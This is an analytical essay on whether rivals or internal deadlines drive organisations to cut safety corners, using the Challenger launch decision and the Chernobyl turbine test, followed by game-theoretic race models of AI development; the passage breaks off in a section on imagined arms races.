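After hearing NASA's objections, Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his recommendation.

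Lund later told the commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove its motors were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail, and he could not. Boisjoly had the same impression. When a commissioner asked where the pressure on Thiokol's managers had come from, he pointed to NASA's comments during the call.

The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol was the only manufacturer of the shuttle's solid rocket motors, and NASA was considering a second supplier. If fear of a rival directly affected the decision that night, the rival was more likely another American rocket maker than Arianespace.

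The evidence for this is circumstantial. Nobody mentioned a second supplier in the testimony the commission quoted about the call. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking, though he was unlikely to say otherwise. A failed motor would also have been much worse for Thiokol's contract than a postponed launch. But the company could see at once that its customer was annoyed, while it was only guessing that the seals might fail. The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that the incentives in NASA's contracts mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule requirements and did too little to promote safety.

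Thiokol was in a stronger position than its managers seem to have realised. Hardy had said he would not overrule them, so they could probably have stopped the launch by repeating their first recommendation against it.

### Can both official findings be right?

The commission ruled out "outside intervention or pressure", by which it meant interference with the people who made the launch decision. One rumour was that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit in time for Reagan's State of the Union address, with a live link to the crew. Investigators interviewed everyone who would have had to arrange the link, and all of them said there was no such plan. NASA also did not schedule such broadcasts in the first 48 hours of a flight, because the crew needed time to adjust.

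The House Committee on Science and Technology looked at a longer period. It found that Congress and the Administration had together decided that the shuttle should launch most of the non-communist world's satellites at an "internationally competitive cost", and that both had largely failed to notice the effect on safety. In its view, NASA had put productivity ahead of safety while trying to change from a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation". The committee included itself among those to blame. It had endorsed NASA's programmes for years, so this admission is more convincing than the same criticism from an outsider.

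Both findings can be true, because the government had encouraged the schedule for years, and the pressure to meet it did not depend on a call from the White House to anyone at Kennedy.

"Quasicompetitive" is a good description of NASA's position. Arianespace could take NASA's customers but could not put it out of business. The government was the shuttle's largest customer, and it covered the difference when flights cost more than commercial customers paid. NASA therefore had less to fear from its rival than Boeing did, which makes its haste harder to blame on competition.

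The commission and the House Committee on Science and Technology disagreed about whether a better warning would have saved the crew. The committee found no evidence that telling senior officials about the engineers' objections would have changed anything. Every level of shuttle management already had information about the faulty joint, and NASA headquarters had been briefed on it in August 1985. Nobody had suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA had chosen to keep flying during a 27-month programme to correct the problem.

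### Did the managers know they were gambling?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had begun her study believing they had broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, studied it and judged it an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident drew on her work.

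Vaughan thought production pressure had become normal in the same way. Managers and engineers had worked under it for so long that it was part of how they judged what was reasonable. They did not have to decide that the schedule or a competitor mattered more than the crew's safety, because they did not see themselves as choosing between the two.

Some of the testimony fits her account closely. Marshall's booster office did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the problem did not enter the system that would have brought it to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager. After serious erosion on a flight in 1985, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich did not know about the restriction or the waivers. At the teleconference, NASA's managers asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concerns, and he admitted that he could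 not, which made his argument weak by their usual standards.

Others thought NASA had knowingly taken a gamble. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared its reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round does not make the next any safer. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that engineers had recognised the problem early enough to redesign the joint, and that NASA and Thiokol had put schedules and cost ahead of safety. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in writing that a failure could kill the crew. The night before the launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong.

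These warnings prove that some people at Thiokol understood the danger, but not that Mulloy and Hardy did. Hardy said he had believed that a second O-ring would hold the gas if the first one was slow to seal, and his advisers at Marshall agreed with him. Vaughan's explanation is fairly convincing for Marshall but less so for Thiokol's managers, who heard their own engineers object for half an hour and then left them out of the decision.

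Nobody mentioned Ariane at the teleconference, but if Vaughan is right, that is weak evidence that competition had no effect, because people do not usually mention a pressure they have stopped noticing. The prices and forecasts are better evidence, and they suggest that Ariane added to a pressure NASA had largely created for itself.

### Leaving the competition

In August 1986 Reagan ordered an end to commercial satellite launches on the shuttle, as The Christian Science Monitor's *World space powers emerge from 1986 slump* reported. He could do this without an agreement with Europe or a promise from Arianespace. The government had plenty of its own satellites to launch, so it could let its rival have the commercial business, whereas Boeing could not have stopped selling airliners.

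In October the House Committee on Science and Technology reported that parts of NASA were still pushing for an unrealistic number of flights. Some of its evidence may have predated Reagan's order, but the shuttle had not flown for nine months, and NASA was already withdrawing from the competition with Ariane.

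## Was the Chernobyl test driven by a deadline alone?

The Chernobyl power station had no rival like Airbus or Ariane that could take its customers, so any pressure to hurry probably came from internal deadlines. The evidence for such pressure is fairly good for December 1983, when Unit 4 entered service, but much weaker for the night of the explosion, when the staff were carrying out a test that they could have postponed. Between those dates, the reactor's designers left a known fault in the control rods uncorrected for more than two years, although no deadline prevented them from fixing it.

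### What was the test for?

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, and its pumps need electricity. The designers of the RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, had to allow for a large coolant pipe bursting just as the plant lost its outside power supply. Diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. In 1976 the chief design engineer proposed that, until they did, the turbine should power pumps that fed water to the core in an emergency. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and it can generate electricity as it slows down. Engineers call this the rundown.

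The plant first tried the idea in 1982, on Unit 3. The turbine's generator could not supply the necessary current for long enough, and engineers decided that its regulating system needed improvement. They tried again with modified equipment in 1984 and 1985, according to a Soviet commission's 1991 report, which the IAEA published as an annex to its own report.

Accounts of the 1985 test differ. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that the voltage fell too quickly. Chernobyl Critical's *Prelude*, an unsigned blog post without references, claims that the staff thought the test had worked but that their oscilloscope failed to record it. Either way, the plant still had no proof that the rundown worked, and the April 1986 test was at least its fourth attempt to prove it.

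### The end of 1983

Unit 4 began producing electricity on 20 December 1983. On 31 December the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document declaring that all the tests had succeeded, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE, which cites the verdict at his 1987 trial. Signing allowed the plant to meet its production plan. WISE adds that if Bryukhanov had refused, thousands of employees could have lost bonuses of up to three months' pay.

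The Soviet commission confirmed the central point, that Unit 4 entered service that month without the rundown test, which should have been part of the checks before start-up. The signature and the bonuses are harder to confirm, and WISE is careless with some other details. For example, it describes a celebration in March 1984 of the unit's first million kilowatt-hours, which a reactor of that size generates in about an hour. But a bonus for finishing by the end of the year would fit the commission's finding that rewards and penalties across Soviet nuclear power encouraged staff to put planned output before safety.

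According to Chornobyl NPP, the organisation that runs the site, other RBMK units also entered service without the test, and no other station with the same model tried it afterwards. Chernobyl Critical suggests that the other stations deleted the rundown test from their regulations, while auditors kept reminding Chernobyl that its results were missing. This explanation needs better evidence, but if it is right, the accident happened partly because Chernobyl took a safety requirement more seriously than the other stations did.

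Other stations skipped the test too. A deadline could still be the reason, since they also had production plans, but their doing the same makes Bryukhanov's decision look less like a desperate act on the last day of the year. Waiting would also have meant losing far more than a bonus. The rundown had already failed on Unit 3 and was still unproven in 1986, so a director who insisted on a successful test might have kept a new power station idle for years.

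The start-up tests that engineers did carry out, at Ignalina and Chernobyl Unit 4 in November and December 1983, revealed a worse problem. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power. The Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the scientific side of the design, warned in a letter of 23 December that an emergency shutdown might have this effect after a reactor had dropped to half power. It thought closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The teams supervising the start-ups proposed changing the rods and limiting the number that operators could withdraw completely.

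If WISE is right, Bryukhanov signed eight days after that letter. If the end-of-year plan did serious harm, it probably did so at this point, because keeping Unit 4 out of service until the designers had corrected the rods would have prevented the accident. But the commission did not report that anyone had suggested this, and older reactors with similar rods were already running.

### A test fitted into a shutdown

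Unit 4 was due to stop for maintenance on 25 April 1986, after more than two years in operation, which made it a convenient time to cut off the turbine's steam for the test. The plant had been attempting the test about once a year, so cancelling it might have meant waiting many months for another chance. That would have been a nuisance, but the plant would not have lost customers, and the test did not depend on the positions of the planets, as an interplanetary launch does.

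The staff also wanted to use the shutdown to measure the turbine's vibrations. According to the CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the notes of a meeting of Soviet leaders that July, this was why the test's supervisor, Anatoly Dyatlov, apparently agreed to keep the reactor running after the turbine's steam supply stopped. Nuclear Engineering International gives a different reason, that the staff wanted to be able to repeat the rundown test. Both explanations suggest that the staff were trying to get as much as possible out of one shutdown, which is a mild form of schedule pressure.

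Delaying the test since 1983 had also made it more dangerous. In an RBMK, water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. When water turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so the reaction can speed up and make more steam. The first load of fuel came with about 240 extra absorbers, which prevented this. By April 1986 only one was left, and three-quarters of the fuel assemblies dated from the first load. A test before start-up would have used a much more stable core.

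### The night of 25 April

The operators began reducing power shortly after one in the morning on 25 April, and before four the reactor was producing about 1,600 megawatts (MW) of heat, half its maximum. They planned to run the test in the afternoon at about 700 MW. At two that afternoon they disconnected the emergency cooling system so it would not inject water during the test. At the same time, the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait.

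WISE suggests that the controller needed the electricity to meet the production plan for April. Dyatlov, whose account appeared in Nuclear Engineering International, said another power station had started up late. He was in a better position to know, and his explanation does not involve a deadline at Chernobyl. The country needed electricity that Friday more urgently than it needed the test.

The emergency cooling system stayed disconnected for the 11 hours before the explosion, and the reactor remained at half power for the first nine. The IAEA's advisory group did not think the disconnection affected the accident, but it was dismayed that the staff had run the reactor for so long without emergency cooling.

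Meanwhile, the staff changed. The chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, went home after six in the evening, and a new shift took over at midnight. WISE reports that the day shift had spent several days learning the procedure, but the night shift had fewer experienced operators and had not prepared for the test. Yuri Tregub, an evening operator, stayed to help. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy head of government who presented the official findings to the CPSU Politburo, also said that the new shift had no proper preparation. Dyatlov insisted that everyone had been briefed, but a briefing just before the test is much less useful than several days of preparation.

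It is less clear that the delay made the reactor itself unstable. When a reactor's power falls, xenon gas builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, so operators have to pull out control rods to keep the reaction going. The advisory group put the later trouble down partly to the hours at half power. However, the plant's log shows the reactor recovering during the wait. Operators tracked the equivalent number of rods still in the core, a figure known as the operating reactivity margin:

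| Time | Margin (equivalent rods) |
|---|---|
| 01:06, 25 April | 31 |
| 07:10 | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | 26 |
| 01:22, 26 April (calculated afterwards) | about 6–8 |

The rules required a shutdown if the margin fell to 15 rods. Dyatlov argued that the morning figure was too low because the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods. The Soviet commission agreed that the calculation was unreliable but still counted the episode as a violation. A test at two in the afternoon would have started with fewer rods in the core than the operators had at eleven that night. The grid controller's request for a delay more clearly harmed the staffing of the test than the condition of the core.

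The reactor became much less stable after midnight. At 00:05 it was running at 720 MW, close to the planned level. Dyatlov said the plan was to keep it there, but that the staff kept reducing power, apparently after a disagreement between two foremen. At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, power collapsed to about 30 MW. Soviet officials at first blamed the operator, but later investigators could not establish the cause.

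More xenon built up, and the operators withdrew more rods to compensate. By about one o'clock they had the reactor steady at 200 MW. The advisory group believed they could not raise the power further, whereas Dyatlov said they stopped there because 200 MW was enough for the test. They shut off the turbine's steam at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within three seconds alarms signalled a rapid rise in power.

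### Was anyone in a hurry?

Dyatlov had drawn up the test programme and was in the control room throughout the final minutes. He remembered that the job should have taken half an hour and that the room was so quiet he turned round when somebody spoke. The shift foreman told the operator to push the reactor shutdown button, and neither man seemed particularly concerned. Dyatlov had agreed with the staff beforehand to use this button as part of the test, although the commission could not establish why the operator pressed it when he did.

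Dyatlov spent almost four years in prison for his part in the accident and had a strong motive to deny being reckless. Shcherbina had the opposite motive, since his commission put most of the blame on the operators. Yet he agreed with Dyatlov, telling the Politburo that the operators had not been reacting to a sudden emergency that might have caused stress and confusion. The two men disagreed about almost everything else, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that nobody was rushing.

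The Soviet commission thought the staff broke rules that night partly out of an old habit of meeting every target, whatever it took. This resembles Diane Vaughan's account of how production pressure became normal at NASA. After several failed attempts and a nine-hour wait, the staff were probably reluctant to cancel the test, even if they were calm.

The test did not help the plant meet its production plan, which weakens this explanation. The reactor was about to shut down for maintenance, and cancelling the test would not have reduced the plant's electricity output. The operators would have had to carry a habit formed by years of production targets into a task that did not count toward them. This is believable, but the commission offered no testimony from the operators to support it.

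By one in the morning, it may also have been too late to prevent the explosion by stopping the test. The commission thought that from about half past midnight the emergency system could no longer shut the reactor down without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. Dyatlov agreed, and argued that the reactor would have exploded whenever somebody pressed the shutdown button. The rules required an immediate shutdown with the margin so low, so operators who abandoned the test and obeyed them might have caused the same explosion. The night shift at Chernobyl had no option as simple as the one open to the people who approved Challenger's launch, who could have avoided the accident that morning by waiting for warmer weather.

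### The fault in the control rods

A control rod slows a reactor by absorbing neutrons. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. As the rod began to descend, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The effect was small if only a few rods were fully raised, but on the night of the accident almost all of them were.

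The IAEA's advisory group later withdrew several of its charges against the operators. No rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 MW. The chief engineer was entitled to authorise disconnecting the emergency cooling system. Normal procedures at low power required the operators to disable the signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. WISE still counts some of these actions among the operators' mistakes.

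The group still faulted the operators for leaving too few rods in the core, but it changed its view of what they could have known. The operators thought the minimum number of rods was meant to help them keep the power evenly spread. Nobody had told them that below that minimum, an emergency shutdown could make the reactor's power surge.

The advisory group still thought that the staff should have stopped when they could not reach the planned power. Dyatlov overstated his case when he called the design the "sole reason" for the accident, since his own staff had brought the reactor into its dangerous state. But the commission described how an automatic power reduction could have led to the same state within about an hour, even without a test or operator error. An ordinary shutdown might then have caused an explosion.

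A deadline is a poor explanation for why the rods were not changed. In February 1984 the design institute proposed that operators be allowed to withdraw completely no more than 150 of the 211 rods. The operating procedures never included this limit. Less than six weeks after the accident, officials announced the main safety improvements.

The obstacle to making the reactors safer was probably cost and complacency more than lack of time. The designers had accepted a less stable core to get more energy from each load of fuel. They had also planned to reduce power gradually in most emergencies, since a sudden shutdown would disrupt a grid that depended heavily on the station. Shcherbina admitted to the Politburo that the safety improvements would make the reactors less economical. These production pressures were not tied to a deadline and would have been just as strong the following year.

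Time pressure may have mattered more when the government chose the reactor, long before anyone planned the test. In 1966 the government approved a plan to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977. Two years later the ministries selected a gas-cooled reactor for Chernobyl, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because the equipment was easier to obtain. The design study had rated the RBMK worst of the three options on engineering and economic grounds. WISE places the decision in 1972 and says the RBMK was chosen because a leading scientist called it the safest and cheapest. That account is hard to reconcile with the commission's dates and documents. If the ministries were worried about the 1977 target, that deadline contributed to the choice of the RBMK.

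### Did Chernobyl have a rival after all?

Chernobyl had no rival to beat in completing the rundown test, because no other station with this model of reactor was attempting it. Rivalry could in principle have led a power station to hurry, since Soviet factories and work teams competed to outdo each other in fulfilling the plan. Officials called this socialist competition, and the winners received honours and bonuses.

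It is more plausible that competition of this kind influenced the opening of Unit 4 at the end of 1983. Even so, the state set the plan and paid the bonuses, and no other station gained Chernobyl's customers or electricity output if Chernobyl was late. The state could also forgive delays. Shcherbina complained that nuclear power station construction had repeatedly fallen behind schedule, so the deadlines were evidently movable. Boeing, by contrast, would have found it much harder to win back an airline that had signed with Airbus.

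Nuclear power once faced serious competition from conventional power stations in the Soviet Union. Medvedev (1989), in *Chernobyl Notebook*, quoted a memoir about the late 1950s, when supporters of conventional stations nearly persuaded the leadership to abandon a nuclear plant at Novovoronezh. The physicist Igor Kurchatov went to the Kremlin and saved it. By the 1980s, nuclear engineers no longer had to fight for their industry's survival in this way.

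The Cold War is a more plausible source of competitive pressure. Medvedev, who had worked at Chernobyl and later for the organisation that managed the country's nuclear stations, wrote that the prestige of nuclear power had been "inflated to the skies". After the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, only senior officials received the full details, and people who raised doubts seemed to be attacking the reputation of Soviet science. In 1974 Anatoly Aleksandrov, who directed the Kurchatov Institute, had responded to worries about radioactive pollution by asking how much a nuclear war would cause.

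Rivalry with the West may help explain this dangerous secrecy. An RBMK near Leningrad had an accident in 1975 that revealed some of the same weaknesses, but the operators at Chernobyl never learned its real causes. One Soviet specialist also traced the industry's faith in written instructions to its years of running military reactors without accidents. But none of this put pressure on anyone to finish a turbine test by Saturday morning, and abandoning the test would have given the United States no advantage.

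### A regulator inside the industry

The Soviet Union's nuclear safety committee began as part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, and became a separate body only about three years before the accident. In 1975 it approved the safety report for Units 3 and 4, although the designers had left out the list of safety rules that their reactor broke. The Soviet commission found that the committee was not independent even after the separation, because it belonged to the same state authorities that built the power stations and generated the electricity.

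Responsibility for inspection was also divided. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the safety committee looked only at the nuclear parts of a power station, while an inspectorate inside the energy ministry dealt with the turbines and generators. The rundown test involved both kinds of equipment, but the plant treated it as electrical work. Fomin approved the programme without an outside review. Shcherbina said that the plant should have consulted the designers and the safety committee about it, but the commission concluded in 1991 that the rules had not required their approval.

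The IAEA's advisory group listed a regulatory system "unable to counter pressures for production" among the broader causes of the accident. This describes what went wrong more precisely than a missed or looming deadline does. The Kurchatov Institute had described the danger in writing in December 1983, but no independent body had the power to keep Unit 4 shut until the designers dealt with it.

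## Why might a rival be harder to resist than a date?

In theory, a rival may be harder to resist than an internal deadline because nobody inside a company can cancel what the rival gains from its delay. Whoever sets an internal deadline can waive it, along with the reprimands and lost bonuses for missing it. The Soviet state had set the date for opening Chernobyl's Unit 4, so it could have allowed a delay, but Boeing had no control over what Airbus would gain if Boeing was late.

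A good argument for delay can achieve less when the pressure comes from a rival. An engineer who wants to postpone an internal deadline has to convince the person who set it. But if a rival is close behind, the company will lose just as much by waiting, even if the engineer convinces everyone there that the product is dangerous. The company also has to guess how much it would lose, since it doesn't know the rival's schedule.

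### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an organisation can finish a project on time only by skipping some safety checks. Skipping them adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cause a loss of 100 units, so hurrying adds an expected loss of 5. The organisation does better to wait if finishing late means missing an internal date, a loss of 3, but to hurry if it means losing a lead to a rival, a loss of 10. Yet if both rivals waited, neither would fall behind the other, and both would avoid the extra risk.

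The result depends on the numbers, since a penalty of 8 for missing the date would also have been a reason to hurry. But the manager who set the date can remove that penalty by moving the date. Removing the penalty for losing the lead requires the rival's cooperation, and the rival may prefer to take the lead.

How hard it is to cooperate depends on what a company gains by getting ahead, as well as what it loses by falling behind. The table gives one company's expected gain or loss:

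| The company's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Hurry, when getting ahead is worth nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Hurry, when getting ahead is worth 10 | +5 | −5 |

If the companies only fear falling behind, each prefers to wait as long as the other does, and their main problem is trusting each other to wait. If getting ahead is worth 10, each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. Both then hurry and get −5, when they could have had 0 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies are unlikely to keep a promise to wait unless somebody enforces it.

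### What if somebody else pays for the accident?

So far the organisation has borne the whole loss from an accident. Suppose instead that it bears only a tenth, and passengers, neighbours or taxpayers bear the rest. Its expected loss from hurrying falls from 5 to 0.5. Losing the lead is still worse than this, but now missing the date is too, since that is a loss of 3. The organisation therefore hurries in both cases.

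With these numbers, the organisation keeps to its internal date whenever it bears less than 60% of the accident's cost. Whether the pressure comes from a rival or a date therefore affects the decision only if the organisation expects to pay for most of the harm itself.

Whether the pressure comes from a rival or a date also affects which remedies would work. If a law made the organisation pay for all the harm, it would choose to miss the internal date, but it would still hurry to keep its lead over a rival. To stop it hurrying, the law would have to make an accident cost the organisation more than 200, which is twice the actual harm, or make the rival wait as well.

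### The race model

A race model describes mathematically how competitors trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one that several later researchers have built on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

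Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins it now faces a greater risk of disaster, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

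*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with *μ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is 2, the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by abandoning every precaution. For that value, the formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

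| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. A team far ahead can take every precaution, but it takes fewer when it sees a rival close behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar difference in a model of two states, where the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength but the state behind is tempted to take risks. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind also tended to choose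 the unsafe option more often.

These results have exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer if every team's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. When skill matters a lot and capabilities are private, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat a large field.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no deadline, and teams with no enmity take every precaution because they lose nothing by taking longer. The model therefore shows that rivalry alone can make teams hurry, even when they assign a disaster a value of zero, but it does not compare rivalry with any other pressure.

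### What do later models change?

A company that gives up its own deadline avoids the accident it might have caused by hurrying, but if it drops out of a race, it may still suffer from an accident its rival causes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. They found that once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they would expect to lose from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

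This makes the argument about rivals stronger for dangers that spread beyond the company responsible. It applies less well to aircraft, because Boeing would have avoided the MAX crashes if it had waited, whatever Airbus did.

A rival may also respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The teams in the 2013 model could not respond this way, because each chose its safety level only once.

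*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other as they develop a technology that can become more dangerous as it advances. A disaster would end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other stops. The heads of two AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, expressed much the same preference in January 2026, when an interviewer asked about a pause that all their competitors would join.

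If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far either will go, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. Both may race until disaster strikes if each would find out too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. But finding out faster does not always help, because when the firms trust each other only moderately, each may carry on until it sees the other stop.

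*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Between racing and keeping pace with safety research, only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only keeping pace is stable when it is high. For risks in between, the firms could settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that breaks an understanding can build a lead before its rival finds out.

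This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the information is of a different kind. Learning that a rival has drawn level gives a company a reason to cut corners, but learning that the rival has slowed down may give it a reason to slow down too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, comes closest to separating the pressures in the worked example. Gan modelled three AI companies going through a dangerous period of rapid progress, and asked how much risk a month's delay would have to remove before a company accepted it. For a company in a race, the threshold is

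*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. The winner's prize is a share *π* of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, the first part is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. A single rule binding all three companies would lower the threshold to *r*, or 0.25%, because no company could gain on the others and the rule would reflect the whole risk.

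In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The chance is 12% if the companies no longer compete for the prize but each still ignores most of the risk it creates, and 33% if they still compete but each counts all the risk from its own research. The two pressures reinforce each other because a much smaller prize makes hurrying worthwhile for a company that counts only a third of the risk it adds. If just one company adopts the slow pace, the others slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

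Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The importance of the contest therefore partly reflects his assumptions, and these percentages are not forecasts. On average, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

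Gan's companies are mildly impatient but have no internal deadlines. By the same formula, a deadline would create as much pressure as the contest if each company lost 2.5% of its expected value for every month of delay. A company is unlikely to lose that much by moving a date it set itself, but a manager whose bonus depended on the date could easily lose a larger share of what mattered to them.

### Can competition make a company safer?

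Customers usually want safe products and can switch to a rival to get them, so safety can win a company business. Race models often leave this out and treat safety only as something that slows a company down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can lead companies to take risks they would rather avoid, but notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

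*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which teams sell products as they compete and share the market in proportion to their speed. If customers discover that a team has been developing unsafely, they stop using its products. Suppose two careful teams would each get half the market, but one could double its speed by cutting corners. It would then get two-thirds of the sales if nobody found out. If the chance of discovery in any round were more than one in four, it could expect to sell less in that round than by being careful.

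The result of the worked example can also change if customers leave after an accident. If losing them raised the cost of an accident from 100 to 250, the expected cost of hurrying would be 12.5, and the organisation would wait even if it lost its lead. A monopoly has less to fear because its customers cannot go elsewhere. People in Kiev who distrusted the Chernobyl plant, for example, could not switch to a company with safer reactors.

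For this to work, customers have to learn about the danger before they buy, or be able to leave once they know. Airlines ordering the 737 MAX knew little about MCAS, and Boeing kept most of its orders even after the crashes. Customers also have to want the safer product. Southwest wanted to avoid simulator training, so Boeing's efforts to please it worked against safety.

Competition is therefore a better safeguard against faults that customers can see and would suffer from themselves. It offers less protection to people who live near a factory or power station but buy nothing from it. And if an accident destroyed every company in an industry, no competitor would be left to win the careless company's customers.

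### A deadline nobody will move

The person who can move an internal deadline may never hear from the people who see the danger, and has a good reason not to move it. If managers move a date whenever anyone asks, people stop taking their dates seriously, so even a sensible manager may keep a deadline that no longer matters much.

A state plan could be particularly hard to appeal against when careers and bonuses depended on it. If WISE is right about the bonuses for starting Unit 4 in 1983, the director of Chernobyl would have disappointed thousands of his employees, as well as his superiors, by delaying the start. In the units of the worked example, a few months' delay might have meant a loss of 3 for the state and 30 for the director. The state also ran the whole nuclear industry, so an engineer who fell out with it had no competing company to join, unlike an engineer at Boeing, who could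 apply to Airbus.

Companies in a dangerous race can ask a government to restrain all of them, but the people running a Soviet power station had no independent regulator and no authority above the government to turn to.

This argument is strong for the director but weaker for the state. The government often tolerated missed dates, and it could have changed the plan without consulting anyone abroad. A rival is harder to resist than a date for people at the top of an organisation, who could otherwise wait. People lower down may have no more control over their own government's plan than over a foreign competitor.

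### How a race turns into a date

Engineers usually experience rivalry as a deadline, as they did at Boeing through its countdown clocks. Senior managers decide when they need a product to stay ahead of competitors, then set engineers milestones to meet that date. An engineer working to those milestones feels the same pressure as one whose deadline has nothing to do with a competitor, and may make the same mistakes when tired.

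If a rival is harder to resist than a date, requests for more time should succeed more often in organisations without rivals. A manager who set a deadline for convenience can easily agree to move it, while one who set it to beat a rival has to weigh the loss of customers. This is difficult to test because people in both kinds of organisation may keep their doubts to themselves, and a request that is never made leaves no record.

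Managers can also blame a competitor for a date they chose for other reasons, such as a budget or a bonus. Even an honest manager may keep a date after the reason for it is gone, because other people have planned around it.

### Racing a rival who isn't there

People can also be wrong about whether they have a rival. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and hurried to catch up. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), American intelligence calculated in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

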